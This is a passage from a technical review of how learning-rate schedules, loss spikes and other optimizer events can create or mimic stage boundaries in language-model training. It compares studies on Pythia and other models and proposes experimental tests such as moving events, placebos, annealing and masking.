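u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

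d = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here δ is the vector from the average representation of tokens in other documents to the average for tokens in this one, and C is the covariance matrix of this document's tokens. A high u means the document is easy to tell apart from others, and d measures how many directions its tokens spread across.

The deeper layers of eight finished models from five families all lay in the same region of the plane spanned by u and d. Song and colleagues measured how much of Pythia-1.4B's deeper half lay in that region at 19 checkpoints. The share jumped from almost zero at step 256 to the vast majority at step 512. A gradual trend would not produce such a jump, so this is stronger evidence of a rapid change than the PELT result.

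A second measure, the *inertia coefficient*, dropped to near zero in the same interval. It describes how much a layer's movement across the plane depends on the previous layer's movement. Song and colleagues could reproduce the drop by averaging an early and a late value of the coefficient, weighted by the share of states in the region, so it adds little independent confirmation. A third measure, of whether nearby paths through the layers draw together, turned positive without jumping.

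They treat the training step as the control parameter of a phase transition, much as temperature controls the melting of ice. But during a linear warmup, the learning rate is proportional to the training step, so this run alone cannot show which of the two matters. With a warmup of 1,430 steps, the learning rates add up to the equivalent of about 23 full-rate steps by step 256 and 92 by step 512. If the change depends on this sum, it would come between steps 23 and 92 in a run without warmup.

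The similarity among the final representations is harder to attribute to a schedule, since the eight finished models came from four institutions with different training recipes. It supports the idea that trained networks end up with similar representations, but it doesn't show when Pythia-1.4B acquired them.

#### A window from step 64 to step 2,000

Bayazit and colleagues dated a transition in Pythia-1B more loosely, to between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Over that span, the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 percent, which is chance, to above 90 percent, and its middle-layer activations changed markedly from one checkpoint to another. A smaller change at 1 billion tokens may reflect easier cases, such as irregular plural subjects, which the model learned before sentences with distracting clauses.

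In steps, this window runs from 64 to 2,000, with the smaller change around 512. It contains the dates from the other two studies and the end of warmup. Agreement with such a wide window is not very informative, since almost any boundary early in training would fall within it.

The rise in accuracy is direct evidence that the model learned something, but it is less clear how suddenly it did so. The test compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect verb form, and the score changes only when the other form becomes more probable. As Hong and Hong recount, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that scores with such thresholds can make smooth progress look like a jump. Hong and Hong use continuous measures to avoid this problem, but these can still respond to the learning rate.

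#### Why agreement across model sizes is weak evidence

Pythia models of different sizes share the number of steps, the shape of the schedule and the order of the training data. If warmup causes a bend in a statistic's curve at a certain step, it may do so in every size. Suppose each size has a 90 percent chance of showing the boundary if warmup caused it, and the same chance if a real transition did. Finding the boundary in ten sizes then gives no more evidence for one explanation over the other than finding it in one.

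If a transition came at exactly the same step in every model size, that might even suggest that the schedule caused it. Larger models often learn faster per step, so a transition that depends on learning could come earlier in them, while warmup ends at the same step in every size. Differences in timing between sizes, such as those van der Wal and colleagues found, are evidence against the schedule being the sole cause.

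Other model families provide a more useful comparison. Bayazit and colleagues found early changes in OLMo-1B at 2 and 4 billion tokens and another change near 33 billion. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, they found a jump in accuracy at 6 billion tokens. The early changes in all three families fall within the first few billion tokens, which suggests that their timing is not peculiar to Pythia's schedule. But large language models usually start training with a warmup, and the three families differ in their data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the learning rate.

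### The order of stages and their dates

The learning-rate schedule may affect the order in which a network acquires its abilities less than it affects when they appear. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with *n-gram* probabilities, which estimate how likely a word is from the few words before it. A unigram probability is the frequency of the word, a bigram probability uses one preceding word, and so on up to five-word sequences.

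In every model, the predictions correlated most strongly first with unigram probabilities and then with those of longer and longer sequences. This held for Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, GPT-2 models trained on different data, and two non-transformer architectures. The correlation peaks overlap, so the shifts are gradual and have no sharp boundaries.

Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models for 4,000 steps each to compare architectures directly. They used a transformer, a state-space model and a modern recurrent network, with six random seeds for each, and every model saw the same text at the same steps. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two models' predictions was at least 0.93. As with the agreement between Pythia models, the shared data order or a shared schedule could explain part of this match in timing.

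The match in order is more convincing, partly because it also appears in a run with a constant learning rate. In that run, the language model of Hoogland and colleagues learned bigrams by step 900 and common three- and four-token sequences during its second stage. A schedule may change how quickly a network learns these patterns, but their order does not depend on a schedule event. The order probably reflects the data, since short patterns recur more often than long ones and the network gets more examples of them.

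Olsson and colleagues (2022) reported that induction heads form in an abrupt transition early in training. Hoogland and colleagues chose the same two-layer architecture so they could compare results. In their model, which they trained without learning-rate warmup or decay, induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

The dates are harder to compare because the number of tokens per step varies. Hoogland and colleagues trained on about 102,000 tokens per step, and induction heads formed in their model after 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, or about steps 440 to 870 in Pythia. Van der Wal and colleagues give step 1,000 for Pythia-like models, or 2 billion tokens. The amounts of text are similar even though only one of the runs used a learning-rate schedule, but the models also differ in size and vocabulary.

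Rahbar argues that the changepoint at step 256 comes before induction heads form, citing Olsson and colleagues as evidence that they form around step 2,000. But Olsson and colleagues studied other models, so their step numbers do not apply to Pythia. Supporting the claim would require measuring both events in the same Pythia run.

How sharp a transition looks may also depend on the optimizer settings. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied how language models that fill in missing words acquire syntax. During a brief window of training, attention heads abruptly specialized in particular grammatical relations and the loss fell steeply. Grammatical abilities followed. They caution that phase transitions of this kind may reflect poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. For example, a badly chosen learning rate could keep the loss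 on a plateau for a long time before it falls rapidly, creating a clear stage boundary. A better learning rate might let the network learn the same structure earlier and more gradually, without a clear boundary.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the main boundaries discussed here. Its last column shows only which optimizer events each comparison can rule out, since several studies have separate evidence that the network learned something.

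| Study and model | Schedule | Reported boundaries | Detector | What the design can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | Constant | Steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 | Plateaus in the LLC | Schedule events; randomly timed spikes are unlikely |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression network | Linear rise to step 250,000, then linear fall | Steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 | Plateaus in the LLC | The peak as the immediate cause, but not the gradual rise and fall |
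| Rahbar, Pythia-410M | Warmup to step 1,430–2,000, then cosine decay | Step 256 | PELT on the steepness of accuracy across layers | The end of warmup, but not warmup itself |
| Rahbar, Pythia-1.4B | Same | None | Same | Not applicable |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B | Same | Between steps 256 and 512 | Jumps in two measures of internal representations | The end of warmup, but not warmup itself |
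| Bayazit and colleagues, Pythia-1B | Same | Steps 64 to 2,000 | Accuracy and similarity of activations | Neither warmup nor its end |
| Van der Wal and colleagues, Pythia-160M | Same | Step 2,000 | Statistical model of weight properties | Randomly timed spikes, but not the end of warmup |
| Michaelov and colleagues, several families | Varies | A consistent order, without sharp dates | Correlation with n-gram probabilities | An order peculiar to one architecture or dataset |
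| Hong and Hong, small character-level model | Not given in the methods section | Epochs 230 to 250 | Statistics of generated text | No schedule event |

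## Tests that separate optimizer artifacts from developmental boundaries

A finished training run can show that a boundary coincides with an optimizer event, but not that the event caused it. To test causation, researchers have to change the event and see whether the boundary changes too, so the strongest tests need new training runs. Tests that reuse saved checkpoints and training logs take less compute but rule out fewer explanations.

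### Moving the event

The most informative test starts from a checkpoint saved while the learning rate was constant. A researcher trains several branches from this checkpoint, starting the decay at a different step in each. All branches begin with the same optimizer state and use the same data in the same order, so they differ only in the schedule. The researcher then plots the step where the boundary appears against the step where the decay began and fits a line.

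Suppose the decay starts at step 20,000 in one branch and at step 30,000 in another, and the detector marks boundaries at steps 20,000 and 29,500. Delaying the decay by 10,000 steps delayed the boundary by 9,500, so the slope is 0.95.

A slope near 1 means that the event determined when the boundary occurred, so coincidence is unlikely. However, an optimizer artifact and an induced transition would both give this slope. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to check whether the network's behaviour changed.

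Two branches give only a rough estimate of the slope. If each boundary date has an error of about 1,000 steps, the standard error of the slope in this example is 0.14. With four branches whose decays start at steps 20,000, 25,000, 30,000 and 35,000, it falls to 0.09, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from 0, but not from 0.95. The public checkpoints that Rofin and colleagues examined cannot give a slope, because each model's decay starts at only one step.

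The four branches share the training before their decays begin, so following each for 15,000 steps after that point takes 95,000 steps in total, compared with 170,000 for four separate runs.

#### Why real transitions move too

A real transition can also move when the schedule changes, because a network usually learns more slowly at a lower learning rate. As a rough model, suppose a transition happens once the cumulative sum of the learning rates reaches a fixed total, measured in steps at the peak rate.

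If the transition needs the equivalent of 25,000 steps at the peak learning rate, and the rate drops to a tenth of its peak at step 20,000, the remaining 5,000 take 50,000 actual steps, so the transition comes at step 70,000. If the rate drops at step 22,000 instead, the transition comes at step 52,000. Delaying the drop by 2,000 steps therefore brings the transition forward by 18,000, a slope of −9 for transition step against drop step.

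A linear warmup of W steps has the same summed learning rate as W/2 steps at the peak rate, so it delays a transition that comes after warmup by W/2 steps.

| What determines the date | Slope when the start of decay moves | Slope when the end of warmup moves |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 1 | 1 |
| The step number, for example because the data change there | 0 | 0 |
| The summed learning rate | 0 if the transition comes before the decay; −9 if it comes after a tenfold drop | 0.5 after warmup, less during it |

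Slower learning alone therefore does not explain a slope near 1. Researchers can test for slower learning directly by comparing branches at equal summed learning rates as well as at equal steps. If the boundaries line up only at equal sums, the transition probably depends on how much training the network has had.

Comparing branches at equal loss serves the same purpose but is less reliable during learning-rate decay. Decay reduces excess loss, so a decayed branch can reach a given loss before it has learned as much as an undecayed one.

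#### A warmup control with three transitions

The 384-step warmup control in *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* is a small version of this test. It used the same model and data as the main experiment, which dated the same three abilities with three random seeds. Each batch contained 409,600 tokens, so tokens can be converted to steps. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published dates.

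| Ability | Main schedule, mean of three seeds | With warmup, one seed | Shift in steps | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling which tokens can occur in a context | 116.3 million tokens | 186.8 million | +172 | 0.45 |
| Identifying the most common token | 234.3 million | 191.7 million | −104 | −0.27 |
| Ranking pairs of tokens by frequency | 247.4 million | 255.6 million | +20 | 0.05 |

The first ability was delayed by 172 steps, which is about what the summed learning rate predicts: 192 steps, if the warmup was linear and the rate otherwise constant. The same ability also appeared under the main schedule. A researcher who looked only at the warmup run would see the transition 72 steps after warmup ended and might take it for an artifact.

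The other two abilities do not fit the prediction. The date for ranking pairs stayed within the range of the three original seeds, while the most common token became identifiable earlier than in any of them. The dating rule may partly explain this. It marks the first checkpoint at which a score reaches 90 percent of its largest gain in the run. If warmup reduced the largest gain, a smaller rise would meet that threshold, and the date could come earlier without faster learning.

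The order of the three abilities stayed the same, but the gap between the first two shrank from 118 million tokens to about 5 million, so the order is better supported than the spacing. The slopes are rough estimates because they come from one seed and one added warmup.

Warmup is harder to vary in isolation than the start of decay. Lengthening it while keeping the same peak learning rate makes the rate rise more slowly, and stopping the rise early leaves a lower peak for the rest of the run. Either change can affect stability as well as when the event occurs.

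#### Steps, tokens and batch size

The choice of time axis can reverse the direction of a shift. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different batch sizes and context lengths. They fitted this formula for when induction heads begin to form:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, increasing the batch from 16 to 512 sequences moves the predicted transition earlier in steps, from about 2,800 to 780, but later in tokens, from about 46 million to 407 million.

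The dates when induction heads formed varied little across three seeds in the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated. Induction heads are a real mechanism, and when they form depends on batch size, so a boundary can move with training settings without being an artifact. The formula has no term for the learning rate, so it can't be used to predict how learning-rate decay would change the date.

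### Training at a constant learning rate

A simpler test is to repeat the run without learning-rate decay. A boundary caused only by the decay will disappear, while a transition independent of the decay should still occur, though perhaps at a different step. A transition induced by the decay may come much later or not at all, so a missing boundary doesn't distinguish it from an artifact. If the boundary still appears, the network or the detector can produce it without decay.

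A constant learning rate worsens the final loss, but developers can make up most or all of the difference later. Yano and colleagues trained models at a constant rate and then lowered the rate to zero during mid-training. At both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, these models had a lower validation loss after mid-training than any model whose rate had already decayed during pre-training. A developer can therefore postpone decay until after a long stretch of pre-training.

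Some recent models already follow such a schedule. *K2-Horizon* describes four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters that warmed up for 3,000 steps and then kept the peak learning rate until step 1,100,000. The rate was constant for more than 99 percent of each run, so a learning-rate change could not explain a boundary at, say, step 500,000. The smallest model in the family used cosine decay, but comparing it with these four would not isolate the effect of the schedule, because it also differs from them in size and batch size.

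Other changes can confound the test, as with the largest K2-Horizon model. At step 210,000, its developers changed the training data and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. A boundary there could come from the data, the learning rate or both. When mid-training began, they changed the weights, learning rate, context length and data at once.

Batch size has to stay constant too. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts batch size during training, reports loss spikes when the batch size increases. The system raises the learning rate along with the batch size, but Adam's running average of squared gradients still reflects the earlier, noisier gradients. For a few steps, the updates are too large for the current curvature, and the loss spikes until the average adjusts to the new gradients.

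Even with a fixed learning rate and batch size, detectors can mark false boundaries, because sharpness still levels off at the stability threshold and loss spikes still occur. A constant rate can also hide real progress, because large steps keep the excess loss high. A missing loss changepoint is weak evidence that the network learned nothing, so researchers should measure its abilities directly.

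### Placebo events

A placebo event is a brief change of the learning rate during a stable part of training. It measures how often a detector marks a boundary when the optimizer changes but the network learns nothing new. The researcher trains two copies of the network from the same checkpoint, lowers the learning rate in one and then restores it, and leaves the other unchanged. A boundary that appears only in the changed copy, without a lasting change in behaviour, is a false alarm.

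Repeating this placebo test at randomly chosen steps gives a false-alarm rate. If a detector responds to 9 of 10 placebos, the estimated rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. If it responds to none of 20, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The test should also record how often several detectors respond together. If all four usually mark the same placebo, their agreement at a real schedule event is weak evidence of a new stage.

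The placebo has to resemble the event under investigation. A tenfold drop that lasts 500 steps may leave no trace if the checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, whereas a permanent drop would affect every later checkpoint. Shallow directions of the loss also have little time to settle during a short placebo. Restoring the rate can itself cause a catapult if the sharpness rose during the drop, so the researcher should raise the rate gradually.

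Early in training, a tiny disturbance can have lasting effects. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same initial weights and the same random batches. At a chosen step, they changed one classifier's weights by about 0.0000001 and later compared the two.

For one architecture, the two networks gave different answers on many test images when the change came before about step 2,500. The loss also rose along the straight line between their weights, which suggests that they had settled in separate low-loss regions. Later changes had far less effect.

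An early placebo branch may therefore differ from its unchanged twin because of this sensitivity rather than the learning rate. A researcher could measure ordinary divergence by adding branches that receive only a tiny change to the weights. Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the sensitive period may have a different length in language models.

#### Keeping the event and removing the ability

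A reverse placebo test keeps the learning-rate schedule but changes the data so that the network cannot learn the ability being studied. If the boundary still appears at the same step, learning that ability did not cause it.

Experiments by Aoyama and colleagues suggest how to test this for induction heads. The heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when the context was longer but only 30 percent of the text chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens. Changing the share of such chunks is the cleaner control because it keeps batch size and context length fixed.

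Running the same detectors on data with and without repetition would show how strongly they respond to a transition whose timing researchers can verify from the attention heads. Placebos cannot measure this response. The two response rates would replace the assumed probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 in the 100-window model of detector agreement. The control could mislead if the altered data also change the loss or gradient noise enough to move the boundary.

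### Annealing or averaging checkpoints

Much of the confounding arises because checkpoints from different parts of a schedule lie at different distances from a minimum, which adds a different amount of excess loss to each. A researcher can reduce this difference by *annealing* every checkpoint before measuring it, which means training it briefly while lowering the learning rate to the same final value. This excess loss then contributes little to the measurements.

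In the earlier one-weight example, if annealing brings the checkpoints from both learning rates to the minimum, both local learning coefficient estimates become 0.33 and the false boundary disappears.

If each checkpoint is annealed, a transition that is independent of the schedule should stay near its original training step. One induced by learning-rate decay may appear earlier, because annealing gives every checkpoint the low learning rate that the transition required. If the ability appears in annealed checkpoints from thousands of steps before the original decay, the network was already capable of the transition by then, and the schedule had delayed it.

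Annealing takes a lot of compute when there are many checkpoints. For the regression network of Hoogland and colleagues, annealing each of the 190 checkpoints for 2,000 steps would take 380,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original run. The network also keeps learning during the anneal, so an ability can appear up to 2,000 steps too early in the resulting curve. Even then, the weights may not settle along shallow directions of the loss.

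#### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints requires no further training. If gradient noise displaces the checkpoints independently around the same minimum, the average of four has a quarter of their mean excess loss. In the one-weight example, averaging four checkpoints reduces the false shift in the local learning coefficient from 0.42 to 0.11.

*K2-Horizon* uses checkpoint averaging instead of learning-rate decay at the end of pre-training. For two of its models, the developers averaged four checkpoints saved 4,000 steps apart, and for two larger ones, six checkpoints saved 5,000 steps apart. They did this only at the end, but an analyst could calculate a moving average over a whole run.

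Checkpoints saved close together share much of their displacement, so averaging removes little of it, but wider spacing makes a transition harder to date. Six checkpoints saved 5,000 steps apart span 25,000 steps, and an average that includes networks from before and after a transition may represent neither. If the two groups lie in separate valleys, the averaged network can have a higher loss than any of the checkpoints in the average.

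Neither method removes every artifact. In the two-weight catapult, the curvature stayed lower after the loss recovered, and annealing would not raise it again. If a boundary remains after annealing, excess loss alone did not cause it, but a lasting change in curvature that leaves the outputs the same still could have.

### Tests for loss spikes

Researchers can sometimes prevent or delay a loss spike, usually by returning to a checkpoint from before the spike and skipping the batches around it. If the spike disappears and the boundary remains, the spike was not necessary for the boundary. If both disappear, the boundary may be an artifact or an induced transition. As a control, researchers can replay the original batches exactly, which should reproduce both the spike and the boundary.

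Developers first used rewinding to rescue training runs, not to test boundaries. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022, had about 20 loss spikes. According to *COPUS*, its developers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike. *ZClip* (2025) reports that the developers also skipped several hundred batches.

In experiments on small language models, *The Role of Quantization* found that skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed later spikes and did not stabilize the run. This delay can help test a boundary, because it works as a version of the moving-event test. If the spike moves 2,000 steps later and the boundary moves with it, that suggests the spike influenced the boundary's timing, whereas a boundary that stays in place was not determined by the spike.

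#### Preventing spikes throughout a run

Changing the optimizer can prevent many spikes at once. Bai and colleagues trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens and found that lowering β₂, which makes Adam's average of squared gradients respond faster, consistently made spikes less frequent. If a boundary appears at the same point with and without spikes, spikes probably didn't cause it. If the boundary disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because β₂ also affects ordinary updates.

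Another control is to vary the architecture. Many language models rescale their internal signals at each layer, and some also learn how strongly to amplify each component afterwards. *The Role of Quantization* compared five pairs of runs with matching seeds and settings, in which only one run of each pair had this learned amplification. The runs with it had far fewer fast spikes. Such pairs could show whether a boundary requires spikes, although the change in architecture might also affect when the network learns.

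Masking individual tokens is less suitable. In the same experiments, excluding the highest-loss tokens, as few as 0.2 percent of the total, removed the visible spikes but slowed convergence. A boundary could then disappear because the network had learned less, even if the spikes had not caused the boundary.

#### Current practice and the training record

Developers now automate much of their response to spikes, and this automatic response can affect a boundary. *Every FLOP Counts*, a 2025 report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps, from wide ones, which can seriously damage performance. The training system it describes skips an update when it detects a spike and randomly returns the data to later batches. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate during the affected step.

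*ZClip* limits the size of gradients that are unusually large compared with their recent average and spread, which prevents some loss spikes. An analyst who sees no spike still needs to know whether the software skipped, shortened or repeated updates, because a series of such changes could also affect the detectors.

The compute needed for rewinding depends on which checkpoints the developers keep. *K2-Horizon* reports saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps, but deleting most of them over time and usually keeping one every 5,000. For its 32-billion-parameter model, replaying 250 steps takes about 5 billion tokens, and replaying 5,000 takes about 100 billion. The test therefore takes much less compute soon after a spike than after the run has finished.

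#### Flagging spikes by a fixed rule

Analysts should identify spikes before they see the detected boundaries. Otherwise, they may count a small bump as a spike only because it lies near a suspicious boundary. A fixed rule flags any raw loss value that is too many standard deviations above a moving average. The OLMo 2 developers summarise spikes in this way with a *spike score*, the share of values that lie far outside the recent range.

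In a long run, a low threshold produces many false flags. If the noise were normal and independent, a log of 1.1 million steps would contain on average about 1,500 values more than three standard deviations above the mean, but only 0.3 more than five above. Real losses have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so a threshold of five can still produce some false flags. A higher threshold misses more small spikes.

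Once spikes are logged, comparing seeds can show whether boundaries tend to occur near them. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has 20 spikes at random times, and a boundary counts as close if it is within 500 steps of a spike. About 18 percent of unrelated boundaries would then be close by chance, so a boundary that is close in two of ten seeds shows no sign of a connection. If it is close in all ten, chance is very unlikely to explain it, but learning may have caused both the spike and the boundary. Testing that would require preventing or moving the spikes.

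### Checking whether the change lasts

The tests so far mainly show whether an event determined when a boundary occurred. To distinguish an artifact from an induced transition, researchers have to check whether the network still computes or behaves differently after it recovers from the event.

After a loss spike, researchers can wait until the loss returns to its earlier course, then compare the network with an unspiked branch that has had the same amount of training. Comparing it only with the checkpoint before the spike would mix the spike's effects with ordinary learning since then. After a learning-rate decay, researchers can raise the rate to its previous value and check what remains. A fall in excess loss should reverse, but a lasting new ability should survive.

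The best measurements test the proposed mechanism as well as the ability. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues used a *prefix-matching score*. They gave the network a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. This score changed slightly earlier than the network's accuracy at continuing the sequence, because accuracy can miss gradual progress.

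A researcher can also disable the heads and see whether the ability disappears. If disabling them has the same effect before and after the event, the event probably did not change how the network performs the task.

Raising the learning rate again can give a misleading result. Large steps may push the network out of a narrow basin that it reached only because the rate was low, erasing a real change in its computation. Such a change is not lasting by the definition used here, but it is more than an effect of excess loss, so researchers should report it separately.

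If a new ability appears between two checkpoints and persists after the recovery, the boundary reflects a real change, but the network might have acquired the ability without the event. If the unchanged branch gains the same ability at about the same time, the event was probably a coincidence.

### Masking events in finished runs

Training new branches from a finished run may be impossible, especially if the run is large. An analyst can still *mask* the known optimizer events by excluding a window of steps around each one, then compare how well the detectors agree with and without masking.

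The analyst should choose the window around each event before looking at the boundaries. The window should start slightly before the event if smoothing or wide checkpoint spacing can shift a boundary earlier. It should last long enough afterwards for excess loss to settle, and longer if sharpness responds slowly. Skipped updates, rollbacks, batch-size changes and data changes also count as events.

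If the analyst removes a window from a loss curve and joins the remaining parts, a changepoint test may place a boundary at the join, because any lasting difference in level between the two sides remains. It is better to run the detectors separately on each part. This matters even more for output trajectories, where a drop in the learning rate can shift a turning point that lies far outside any reasonable window.

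In the 100-window model, masking the two event windows reduces agreement between two detectors from 0.44 to 0.17, while masking two ordinary windows leaves it at 0.44. Comparing event masks with randomly placed masks therefore shows whether the events contribute more to the agreement than other parts of the run. The published result should include the agreement under each kind of mask and the number of boundaries inside the masks.

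Masking also removes real transitions. Two separate 10,000-step masks in a 100,000-step run remove, on average, a fifth of the transitions that occur at random times and nearly all of those that the masked events induced. Low agreement after masking therefore does not show that the run had no stages, and an analyst should describe the masked boundaries as undecided rather than false.

Masking works best when events are short and the learning rate is otherwise constant. In the Pythia models, the rate changes throughout training, so masking every change would exclude the whole run. Masking only the end of warmup removes the sharpest event but leaves the gradual drift.

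### From test results to a decision

No single result can settle every verdict. Moving the event gives the best evidence about timing, while behavioural and mechanistic measurements show whether the network changed. In the table, a *twin* is a branch from the same checkpoint without the event, and an *independent stage* is one that doesn't need the event to begin.

| When the event moves | Without the event | After annealing | Behaviour and mechanism | Decision |
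|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary moves with it; slope near 1 | Boundary absent | Boundary absent, or still present only in curvature | No lasting difference from the twin | Optimizer artifact |
| Boundary moves with it; slope near 1 | Transition absent or much later | Transition present, possibly earlier | Lasting difference from the twin | Induced transition |
| Boundary stays, or lines up at equal summed learning rate | Boundary present | Boundary present | The same lasting change in both branches | Independent stage |
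| Boundary moves with it; slope near 1 | Boundary absent | Not tested | Not tested | Undecided between artifact and induced transition |
| Not tested; boundary lies inside a mask | Not tested | Boundary present | Lasting change, but no twin | Undecided between induced transition and independent stage |
| Not tested; boundary lies outside all masks | Not tested | Boundary present | Lasting change, but no twin | Probably an independent stage if the learning rate was constant; otherwise undecided |
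| Slope varies between seeds or detectors | Results conflict | Results conflict | Any | Undecided |
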